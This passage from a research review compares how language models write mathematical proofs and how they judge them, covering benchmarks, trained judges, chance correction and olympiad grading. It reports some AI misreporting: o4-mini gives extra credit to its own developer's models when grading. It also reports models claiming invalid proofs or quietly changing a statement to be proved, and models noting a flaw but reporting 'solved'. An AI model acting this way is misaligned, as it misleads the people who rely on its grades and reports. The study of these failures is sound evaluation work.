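| GPT-5.5-high | 46.1 | 53.3 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0 | 54.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.9 | 44.5 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.7 | 53.0 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
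| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.0 | 48.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8 | 46.5 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 16.7 | 27.0 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.2 | 20.5 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

All figures are percentages, and "xhigh" and "high" are effort settings of the same model. The identical verdict rates in the last two rows may result from a copying error.

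Claude Opus 4.8 is among the best provers but one of the most lenient judges. It accepts almost every valid proof but also most invalid ones, much like gpt-oss-120b, which can prove very little. GPT-5.5-xhigh tends to be too strict instead. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them through excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real error.

### Why asking for a reason lowers the score

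The researchers had gpt-oss-120b compare each judge's explanation with the experts' notes to catch judges that reject an invalid proof for a bad reason. A rejection gets full credit if the judge found all the relevant errors and reported no significant false ones. It gets 0.75 if the judge found the fatal error but missed smaller errors or reported a few minor false ones, and 0.5 if the verdict is right but the reasons are mostly wrong. Experts agreed with gpt-oss-120b's comparisons 96.7% of the time.

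Judges don't have to explain why they accept a valid proof, so the explanation requirement lowers almost only the scores on invalid proofs, by 12.3 points on average. GPT-5.5-xhigh keeps about 75% of its credit for rejections and Claude Opus 4.8 keeps about 92%, so when Opus does reject a proof, it has usually found what the experts found.

Because a wrong reason earns half credit, the 55.1% for GPT-5.5-xhigh isn't the share of invalid proofs it rejected for the right reason. Under the scoring rules, that share could be anywhere from about 37% to 73%. For Opus, the range is about 32% to 38%.

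### The judge behind the proving scores

The proving scores come from another model, which the researchers trained as a judge. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and collected about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs of the benchmark's problems. Most of these proofs were flawed, so training on them alone would have taught the judge to reject too many proofs. The researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added to the training data about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 had accepted.

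They trained the judge by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward was the same graded credit for verdicts and reasons. The finished judge has a reference solution and evaluates each proof eight times, accepting it only if all eight verdicts are positive. The table shows how each addition affected its verdicts on 94 labelled proofs kept out of training.

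| Version of the judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward for verdict and reason | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| With more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| With eight readings | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |

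The repaired proofs helped most. Requiring the judge to accept a proof on all eight readings made it reject surprisingly few additional valid proofs. A judge that accepts 81.4% of valid proofs on one reading would accept only 19% of them eight times in a row if its mistakes were independent, so it must be making nearly the same mistakes on each reading.

GPT-5.5-xhigh had a balanced F1 of 70.6% on these proofs, so the trained judge is a reasonable choice. However, the judge scores proofs from some of the models that were used to make it, and it could favor their style. It is a trained version of Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were used to help decide which repaired proofs counted as valid.

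The judge's error rates also can't be used to correct the proving scores. If it accepts 79.4% of valid proofs and 15% of invalid ones, GPT-5.5-xhigh's score of 48.9% on doctoral problems implies that about 53% of its proofs are valid. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives −20%, which is impossible, so the judge must reject more than 85% of that model's invalid proofs, probably because they are easier to reject than the difficult cases in the labelled set. The large differences between models are probably real, but the percentages depend heavily on the judge.

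### Do better provers judge better?

The researchers compared models' proving and judging abilities on 31 doctoral problems that appear in both tasks, with 91 proofs to judge. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The correlation between proving scores and balanced F1 on judging was only 0.21. With 11 model configurations, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, so it doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated.

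Proving correlated much more strongly, at 0.78, with the score on invalid proofs. The researchers conclude that finding critical errors is closely related to building rigorous proofs. That may be right, but better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs (the correlation with accepting them was −0.49). GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted just 53% of the valid proofs in this subset. Better provers could therefore be stricter in general, which would explain part of the 0.78 correlation even if they are no better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. The sample is also small. Most acceptance rates are multiples of 1/92, which suggests only 23 valid proofs, each judged four times.

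GPT-5.5-xhigh's mistakes as a prover differ from its mistakes as a judge. Of its 94 failed proofs, 44% went wrong at the start, for instance by trying to disprove a true statement, and 28% contained faulty reasoning in the middle. Of the 112 invalid proofs it wrongly accepted, 66% contained faulty reasoning. The researchers infer that a model can avoid an error in its own proofs and still overlook it in someone else's. This is plausible for individual cases, but the percentages don't show that the model is especially likely to miss faulty reasoning. If most of the invalid proofs in the test contain faulty reasoning, most of those it wrongly accepts will too, even if it misses every kind of error equally often.

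### Unequal chance levels

A judge that tosses a coin is right half the time, but random text is never a proof. GPT-5.5-xhigh's verdicts have a balanced accuracy of 76.1%, which is higher than either of its proving scores, though the coin would get 50% of the way there. A standard correction rescales a score so that chance becomes 0 and perfection stays at 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

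Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use this formula because their tests have different numbers of options. A score of 60% becomes 0.2 on a yes-or-no test but 0.5 on a test with five options.

Chance is one half for balanced accuracy, so the corrected score is TPR + TNR − 1. This correction lowers GPT-5.5-xhigh's judging score to 52%, between its two proving scores, and Claude Opus 4.8's to 34%, below both of its proving scores. Balanced F1 has no single chance level to subtract, because a judge that guesses can score anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how often it accepts.

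The choice of correction can even decide which ability comes out ahead. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The formula above turns this into 68%, so the model recognizes scores better than it recalls them. Davidson and colleagues correct by subtraction instead. If a share α of the proposed answers is wrong, they use

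corrected score = score − max(α, 1 − α)

With half of the answers wrong, this gives 34%, so recall is higher. Subtraction works for comparing judges with one another, but a perfect judge would score only 50%, so the result isn't on the same scale as recall.

### Facts that a model can recognize but not recall

Davidson and colleagues' main finding doesn't depend on the correction. They trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The training text contained only plain statements of the facts, with no questions about them. In every model, the ability to verify a fact developed before the ability to state it, and for a period verification was well above chance while recall was near zero.

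Verification also lasted longer than recall when training continued on unrelated facts. Recall collapsed, while verification declined gradually and then leveled off. When the researchers replaced an answer in the training data with a new one, without any indication that the old answer was now wrong, the models began giving the new answer but accepted both as correct.

This seems to contradict Song, Zhang and colleagues, who found that filtering a model's answers to trivia questions hardly helped, but both results can hold for the same model. In the Song and Zhang study, models could only choose among answers they had written themselves, so being able to recognize the right answer couldn't help a model that never wrote it. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer, as a user does when asking whether something is true.

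Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, where checking takes fewer steps than solving, and aesthetic ones, where a model may recognize good writing that it couldn't produce. An isolated fact has no steps to check, so the order in which models learn facts is weak evidence of whether they learn to check a proof before they can write one.

### Whose work the model judges

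The source of the chains can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge solutions by all 15. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

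Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so harder problems don't explain the drop. In their examples, weaker models contradicted themselves, while stronger ones made an early mistake and built on it consistently. Mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate the drop, since answers marked wrong are more likely to be correct when they come from a strong model.

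The same pattern affects how useful a judge is. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the lead shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. The results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, none of them close to the current best, but they show that a judging score depends on both the judge and the models whose work it judged.

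When a model judges its own work, whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often models agree with themselves. In one of their 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In others, it writes a deliberately flawed explanation or an example of a concept, then judges whether the result fits the instructions. The tests covered 10 models and 491 concepts, and consistency varied widely between models.

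Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models more often repeated medical errors that physicians had confirmed, after allowing for differences in medical knowledge. They estimate that a model whose corrected consistency is 0.2 higher has about 25% higher odds of repeating an error.

One possible reason is that a model can agree with its own answer without checking it. A model that approves whatever it has written will look consistent on many of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model with a mistaken belief can also apply it both when writing an answer and when judging it. The relationship became much weaker when they left out a test in which models write a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then assess it. Some of the medical errors are similar, such as advice that is broadly right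 but omits a necessary warning.

More consistent models made more errors, but within a model, consistency on a concept didn't predict errors on that concept. The result is a good reason not to treat consistency as evidence of correctness. It is only weak evidence that consistency causes errors, because the comparison covers 10 models that differ in many other ways.

### Judging answers or judging steps

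Studies that label solutions by their final answers tend to find that solving and judging are closely related. Across Zhou and colleagues' 15 models, balanced accuracy at judging rose almost linearly with solving ability. This could be because judges solve the problem themselves and compare answers, as some did in the examples. A better solver would then be a better judge, whether or not it reads the steps. Comparing answers is often impossible for the proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, and it doesn't expose the flaws in VAIR.

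The same shortcut could explain a surprising result about training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. One copy received a reward for solving mathematics problems correctly. The other received a reward only for correctly judging its own answers, half of which were right. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems and accuracy at judging a different model's solutions.

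| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge solutions solved problems about as well as copies of the same models trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. For the largest model, the copy trained to judge used about a quarter as much text as the copy trained to solve. When Chen and colleagues gave models the beginning of a solution into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes, the copies trained to judge recovered more often.

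They conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve doesn't improve judging. The second claim fits the two smaller models better than the largest, which gained 4.4 points at judging when trained to solve and 5.0 when trained to judge. They didn't test larger models.

The first half is less surprising if judging included solving. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so a model could earn it by solving the problem again and comparing the results, which would be practice at solving. The experiment didn't reward models for finding the faulty step in a solution with a right answer, which would test whether careful checking also makes them better solvers.

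### Difficulty

Averages over easy and hard problems can hide large differences. In Zhou and colleagues' study, judges accepted correct solutions more often as problems became easier, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. Part of this pattern would appear if judges solved the problems themselves, because on hard problems they would often get a wrong answer and then reject a correct solution that disagreed with it.

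How closely judging ability follows solving ability also depends on problem difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at around 65%, and the better solvers were hardly better judges. On easy problems, small differences in solving ability among the strongest solvers corresponded to large differences in judging ability.

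These results help reconcile the strong relationship in *Variation in Verification* with the weak one in *AdvancedMathBench*. *Variation in Verification* tested models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, including some that could solve very little. *AdvancedMathBench* used hard problems, and most of the models it tested were among the best available in mid-2026. A relationship that is obvious across a wide range of abilities can be hard to see among models that are all strong.

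### Impossible problems in engineering

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and one made impossible by a single change. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down, and the loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the same end 2.84 mm lower than before. Models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

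Models that solved more of a separate set of 25 sound problems also tended to reject more of the 30 impossible ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 sound problems and rejected 28 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

A model can notice that a problem is flawed and still not reject it. Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 attempts. In all 12 replies the model pointed out the flaw, and in 11 it solved a corrected version and reported "solved". A program that read only the last line of such a reply would miss the flaw.

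The options in the answer format also affected the results. In a later test, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but solved 19 of the sound ones, down from 24. Results for the same model also varied over time. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three runs, then 12 in a fourth with the same prompt.

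These tests measure whether a model notices a bad premise while solving a problem. Yang and Wang also gave 13 of the models an ordinary judging task, with 21 worked solutions that each contained one planted error and 21 that had none. Opus 4.8 found all 21 errors and raised no false alarms. It can evidently check engineering work when asked, so its low rejection rate in the other test mainly shows that it didn't apply this ability, or didn't report the result, without being asked.

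The model gpt-oss-120b solved only 11 of 52 standard mechanics problems but found 20 of the 21 planted errors without a false alarm. Corrected for chance, its scores were 21% for solving and 95% for judging. The problems require long calculations by hand, which a judge can check one step at a time, so the usual argument that checking is easier should apply. The same model rejected only 39% of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, where the errors arose naturally and the researchers had selected proofs that were hard to judge.

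### Comparisons that survive

The difference between gpt-oss-120b's producing and judging scores in engineering is large enough to remain after any reasonable correction for chance, though planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Most such differences are much smaller, and subtracting one score from the other is then risky because the result depends on the chance level, who wrote the chains and how the researchers selected them. The production-evaluation gap in VAIR has the same problem, since a solving rate and a rate of rejecting flawed solutions have different scales.

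Comparing two judges on the same chains is safer, provided that both rates are known. On the proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 is clearly more lenient than GPT-5.5-xhigh, regardless of what either can prove. The large differences between models on VAIR remain valid for the same reason. Comparing one model before and after training is also sound if the test stays the same, so Chen and colleagues' measurements are more convincing than their explanation. When a model filters its own answers, accuracy before and after filtering is measured on the same scale, so the gain needs no correction.

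Comparing rankings avoids the problem of different scales, but it requires many models with a wide range of ability, and separate figures for valid and invalid chains. Without separate figures, a correlation may only reflect that some models are stricter than others.

None of these studies has compared proving and judging using expert verdicts for both tasks. *AdvancedMathBench* comes closest because it uses the same 31 problems for both, but experts labelled only the proofs that models had to judge. To compare the two abilities properly, experts would also have to grade the proofs that models wrote for the proving task.

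## Generated chains graded by experts and by other models

Somebody has to read a model's proof to grade it, because there is no short answer to check. Researchers now grade these proofs with the procedure used in mathematics competitions.

### Marking a proof

Olympiad graders usually mark each solution out of 7 points. They follow a marking scheme that lists the steps that earn points, so a contestant who solves part of a problem receives partial credit. In a problem about the digits of n^k in base 2n, for example, the scheme that Ospanov and colleagues reproduce gives one point for finding a formula for each digit.

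*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) used this procedure on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest with six proof problems. The organizers don't publish marking schemes, so the researchers wrote their own, based on solutions they had taken from a problem-solving forum and checked. All four graders had been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them graded each solution independently, and they could give points for a sound approach that the scheme didn't cover.

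The published scores average the two grades, which leaves disagreements unresolved. Ospanov and colleagues describe a stricter standard, in which graders also reconcile their differences.

### Olympiad scores in 2025 and after

Eleven reasoning models each wrote four solutions to every USAMO problem. The best, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Seven models scored 2 points or fewer.

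The most common failure was flawed logic. Models also called essential steps trivial, or noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfies a problem's conditions, then gave just "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

Of the four models that scored above 5%, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was released before the problems were public, so the other three models' training data could have included solutions. Six problems were also too few to reliably rank the models within the top four or within the rest.

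These scores went out of date quickly. On *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, the leading public models still scored below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the same contest. The MathArena team later had the official juries of two university competitions, the 2025 Putnam and Miklós Schweitzer, grade models' proofs. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that by 2026 the team had retired all its competition tests, including one based on the 2026 USAMO, because models had become too good for the tests to distinguish between them and contamination was a growing concern.

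### Right answers with invalid proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts labeled 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. They judged 43% correct.

One part of the collection compares answer accuracy with proof correctness on the same competition problems. The researchers kept only the solutions that reached the correct final answer and had the experts read them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had similar answer accuracy, but when a solution also needed a valid proof to count, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Answer matching alone would therefore have missed most of the difference between these two models.

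Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

Some newer models are much more candid when they can't prove a statement. For its BrokenArXiv test, the MathArena team asks models to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. A model gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for quietly changing the statement, 2 for admitting that it changed the statement or couldn't prove it, and 3 for pointing out that the statement is false. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and admitted that it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91.

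Not every strong model behaves this way. In the October edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, but Gemini 4 Argon scored only 39.8%, below the 66.7% that a model would score by always declining.

BrokenArXiv also makes grading much easier because any claimed proof must be wrong. The grader, a language model, only has to classify what the response does. It agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses, and a review found that the person was wrong in three of the five disagreements. The test measures honesty about failure, though, so a model could do well on it while writing flawed proofs of true statements.

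### How reliable the experts are

Two experts graded about 10% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. If each expert errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5% per expert. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked an error, so the experts' mistakes were probably concentrated in flawed proofs. If all their mistakes were in flawed proofs, and 57% of the proofs were flawed, each expert would have missed an error in about 9% of the flawed proofs. The true rate could be higher, because two experts who miss the same subtle error agree with each other.

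Partway through the project, the experts also began to receive summaries by o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. The experts said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. The researchers checked whether the summaries had biased the experts toward o4-mini's own judgments and found no significant change in how often the experts and o4-mini agreed.

Experts also need a standard for how much rigor to demand, so careful reading can't settle every case. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a harder test whose organizers paid experts to spend two days at Harvard reviewing solutions by AI systems. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, as journals do when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Some solutions fell at this threshold, which left the final scores slightly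 uncertain.

### Language models as graders

Petrov and colleagues also tested whether models could replace their experts. They gave three models the USAMO solutions along with the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. The table shows average totals out of 42 for six of the eleven models.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Experts | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
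|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

The model graders were far too generous, and their rankings differed from the experts'. o4-mini came fourth in the experts' ranking but first in its own grading. QwQ, which solved almost nothing, came first when o3-mini did the grading. The researchers suspect that QwQ's simple solutions were easier for a model to follow.

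o4-mini came closest to the experts overall, but it gave solutions by OpenAI models, its own developer's, 41.3% more points after allowing for the experts' grades. For Claude 3.7, from Anthropic, the figure was 8.1% more, and for o3-mini, also from OpenAI, it was 3.7% fewer. Favoring its own developer's models is therefore a habit of o4-mini that not every grader shares.

Models did much better on the Open Proof Corpus. On 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the expert label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when the researchers took a majority of five verdicts, which is about as often as two experts agree with each other. Weaker models agreed with the experts less often. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below the roughly 64% that a grader would get by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the proofs were correct.

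Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the better results to newer models, clearer prompts, a larger set of problems and the simpler task of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The share of valid proofs probably matters too. When hardly any proofs deserve points, as with most of the models on the USAMO, nearly all the points a lenient grader awards are mistakes.

Models also had trouble judging their own proofs. Of the four models compared, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were each least accurate on their own proofs, but Qwen3-235B was not. o3 judged only 76.9% of its own proofs correctly. Gemini judged 91.6% of the same proofs correctly, so they can't have been unusually hard to judge.

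Comparing proofs may be easier for a model than grading them one at a time. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and chose one by giving each a verdict or a grade, the share of correct proofs rose from 26% to 36%. It rose to 47% when o4-mini instead compared the proofs in pairs.

### Reference solutions and grading instructions

Giving graders a correct solution has helped them only slightly. In the Open Proof Corpus, a reference solution changed the accuracy of eight graders by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Ospanov and colleagues found a modest average gain when they supplied both a reference solution and a marking scheme.

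Ospanov and colleagues describe two other projects on this question. One produced IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 human gradings of proofs. Graders built with Google's Gemini correlated well with the human grades, although a grader that scored every proof two points higher than the humans did would correlate perfectly. The other, ProofGrader, examined how agreement with experts depends on the model, the marking scheme, the reference solution and whether several graders are combined.

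The choice of instructions can make a larger difference. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, needed a grader to train a small model to write proofs. They tested five prompts on 438 solutions that people had already graded, using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Their measure first subtracts the average grade for each problem:

A = grade of this solution − average grade of all solutions to the same problem

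They then took the average difference between the grader's values of A and those based on the human grades.

| Prompt | Average difference from human grades, in points |
|---|---|
| From the Open Proof Corpus | 1.57 |
| Simple | 1.56 |
| ProofBench | 1.43 |
| GIMO | 1.36 |
| ProofBench, strict version | 1.21 |

Because of the subtraction, uniform leniency does not affect the measure. That suits training, where the model learns from differences between solutions to the same problem. But uniform leniency matters a great deal when reporting how good a model's proofs are, so the prompt that scores best on this measure isn't necessarily the best one for reporting.

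The strict prompt requires the grader to follow the marking scheme, whereas the scheme is advice in the ordinary ProofBench prompt. As printed, the strict prompt is inconsistent about proofs that take a different route from the scheme. It requires equivalent credit for a different valid method, but it also includes an instruction to "auto-penalize" the omission of a step in the scheme.

In a second test, adding a reference solution made the grades slightly worse. This evidence is weaker because the grades were checked against Gemini 3 Pro's grades rather than human ones.

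Qu and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Pro to score the finished models. A member of their team with experience grading model-written proofs reviewed a sample and agreed with Gemini's scores on most problems, though Gemini's were occasionally slightly higher. The scores differed substantially on one proof, a long calculation for an IMO problem, which the human grader rejected for an algebraic error and too many gaps. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the models being compared, and it came first on both sets of proof problems. It may deserve that rank, but the scores it gave its own proofs are weak evidence for it.

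### Requiring both a right answer and a sound chain

Errors by a model grader can also affect conclusions about training. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Some researchers argue that this training only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find with enough attempts. They point to Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Trained models score higher at K = 1, but the original models catch up as K grows.

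In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that many of these successes are lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME, an American high-school contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 1 − 0.999^1024 = 64% chance of including the right answer. Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain are correct.

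One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on answers alone, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On two years of AIME problems, the original model caught up under Pass@K but stayed clearly behind under CoT-Pass@K. The gap was smaller on easier problems, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

They also explain how rewarding correct answers could improve chains. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose 30% of chains are valid, and valid chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while invalid ones do so 20% of the time. The average success rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. Valid chains usually score above this average and invalid ones usually score below it, so training makes valid chains more likely. But an invalid chain that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a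 valid chain that does.

The comparison on AIME depends on a model judge, because there were too many chains for people to read. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gave several verdicts on each chain, and the researchers counted the results in three ways, requiring at least one, a majority, or all of the verdicts to be positive. What appears to be the same model scored 70.7% on the Open Proof Corpus, not far above the 64% it would get by rejecting every proof. The judge was not strong, although AIME solutions are probably easier to judge than olympiad proofs.

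The judge's errors could affect the result in either direction. If it wrongly rejected valid chains from the original model, it would create a false gap. To check for this, Wen and colleagues read chains from problems where the original model had occasionally found the right answer but the judge had rejected every chain. They agreed with the judge on the rejections they describe.

Wrong acceptances are harder to rule out, because with many attempts, one wrong acceptance is enough for a problem to count as solved. The trained model reaches right answers more often, so it may have more chances to benefit from wrong acceptances. Requiring every verdict on a chain to be positive helps only if the judge doesn't keep missing the same mistake.

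Some of the evidence doesn't depend on this judge. On programming problems, which are graded by running the code, a model trained with answer rewards stayed ahead of its predecessor even with many attempts. Wen and colleagues also trained models on chains from different stages of the original training, and the models trained on later chains did better on new problems. These results make it plausible that answer rewards improve reasoning, though neither directly tests whether the mathematical chains are valid.

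### Differences between correct proofs

Once models can write correct proofs, readers may care about other qualities. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, introduce ProofRank, which uses 382 competition problems to compare proofs on five measures:

- Conciseness: how little of the text another model can remove without changing the argument.
- Computational ease: how far the proof avoids long calculations.
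- Cognitive simplicity: how easy the ideas are to follow.
- Diversity: how many different techniques a model uses across four attempts.
- Adaptivity: whether a model can write a correct proof with a technique that the user requests.

For conciseness, the researchers divide the length of the original proof by the length of the shortened one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. For diversity, a model groups the correct proofs by technique, and the score is the entropy of the groups:

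H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

P(C) is the share of a model's correct proofs that use technique C. Four correct proofs score 0 if they all use the same technique, log 2 if they split evenly between two techniques, and log 4 if each uses a different one.

The researchers don't treat these scores as grades, because a beginner may want details that an expert finds tedious. Adaptivity is the only measure for which one direction is always better. Most of the measures were only weakly related to accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs, and GPT-5.6 Sol was best at using a requested technique.

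ProofRank compares two models only on problems that both solved correctly, since a wrong proof can be short and elegant. gpt-oss-120b judges correctness by checking the final answer and then whether each step is justified. Using problems with known answers was meant to make judging easier for a relatively weak model. But Sun and colleagues found that judges often overlook missing steps when the final answer is right, as it should be in any proof that passes the first check. Petrov and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b's judgments of 200 solutions with GPT-5.4's and resolved the disagreements by hand, which gave gpt-oss-120b an accuracy of 93.5%. A judgment would still count as correct if both models overlooked a flaw.

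### Grading the chains a model is most confident in

People who use a model usually see one output, so the average quality of all its possible outputs may not be what matters to them. Pathak and colleagues therefore grade only the chains in which a model is most confident. The model writes 16 chains for each problem. Its confidence in a chain is the average probability of the 10% of words and word fragments in that chain that were least likely according to the model. The researchers keep the most confident 10% of all the chains and have GPT-4o-mini grade a sample. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

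Nine small open models ranked very differently on this score than on answer accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B fell from first to seventh, while a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from eighth to second. Two models that both solved 63.6% of the problems in one mathematics set differed by 16.5 points on this score.

The most surprising result was for Phi-4-Reasoning, which scored 81.5 on the most confident half of its chains but only 69.7 on the most confident tenth, although 79.3% of the chains in that tenth had correct answers. Many of these chains were a short solution followed by degenerate text. They may have ranked as confident because repetitive text is easy for models to predict.

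That would make the score more informative about which outputs a confidence filter selects than about how well a model reasons. The DeepSeek model in second place got only 42.9% of the answers right, so its score is a poor reason to prefer it. GPT-4o-mini also saw the correct answer while grading, which may have raised the scores it gave to flawed chains that reached that answer.

### Familiar puzzles with new answers

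Memorized solutions can make chains look better than the reasoning behind them. In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles, with small changes that alter the answers. Leading models from 2024 and 2025 were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variants. They often reproduced the original solution, even though it no longer fitted the facts.

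To see where the chains went wrong, the researchers graded 50 of them sentence by sentence, 10 from each of five small open models. They separated each step's premise from its conclusion to identify steps where a false premise leads to a true conclusion, which they call "fortuitous correctness". The Hindi chain for the bike trip has the same kind of flaw, since it misplaces the second stop but still gets 25 miles. Roughly half the graded steps were sound, and fewer than 6% were fortuitously correct.

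GPT-4o applied the same categories and agreed with the human graders 71% of the time. That may be enough to tell which models make many errors, but it is too low for counting a kind of error that occurs in only a few percent of steps.

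## Generated chains checked by a program

A program can check every step consistently, but each step must be in a form it can process. The easiest way to ensure this is to build the problems from a formal language.

### Sentences that a parser can read

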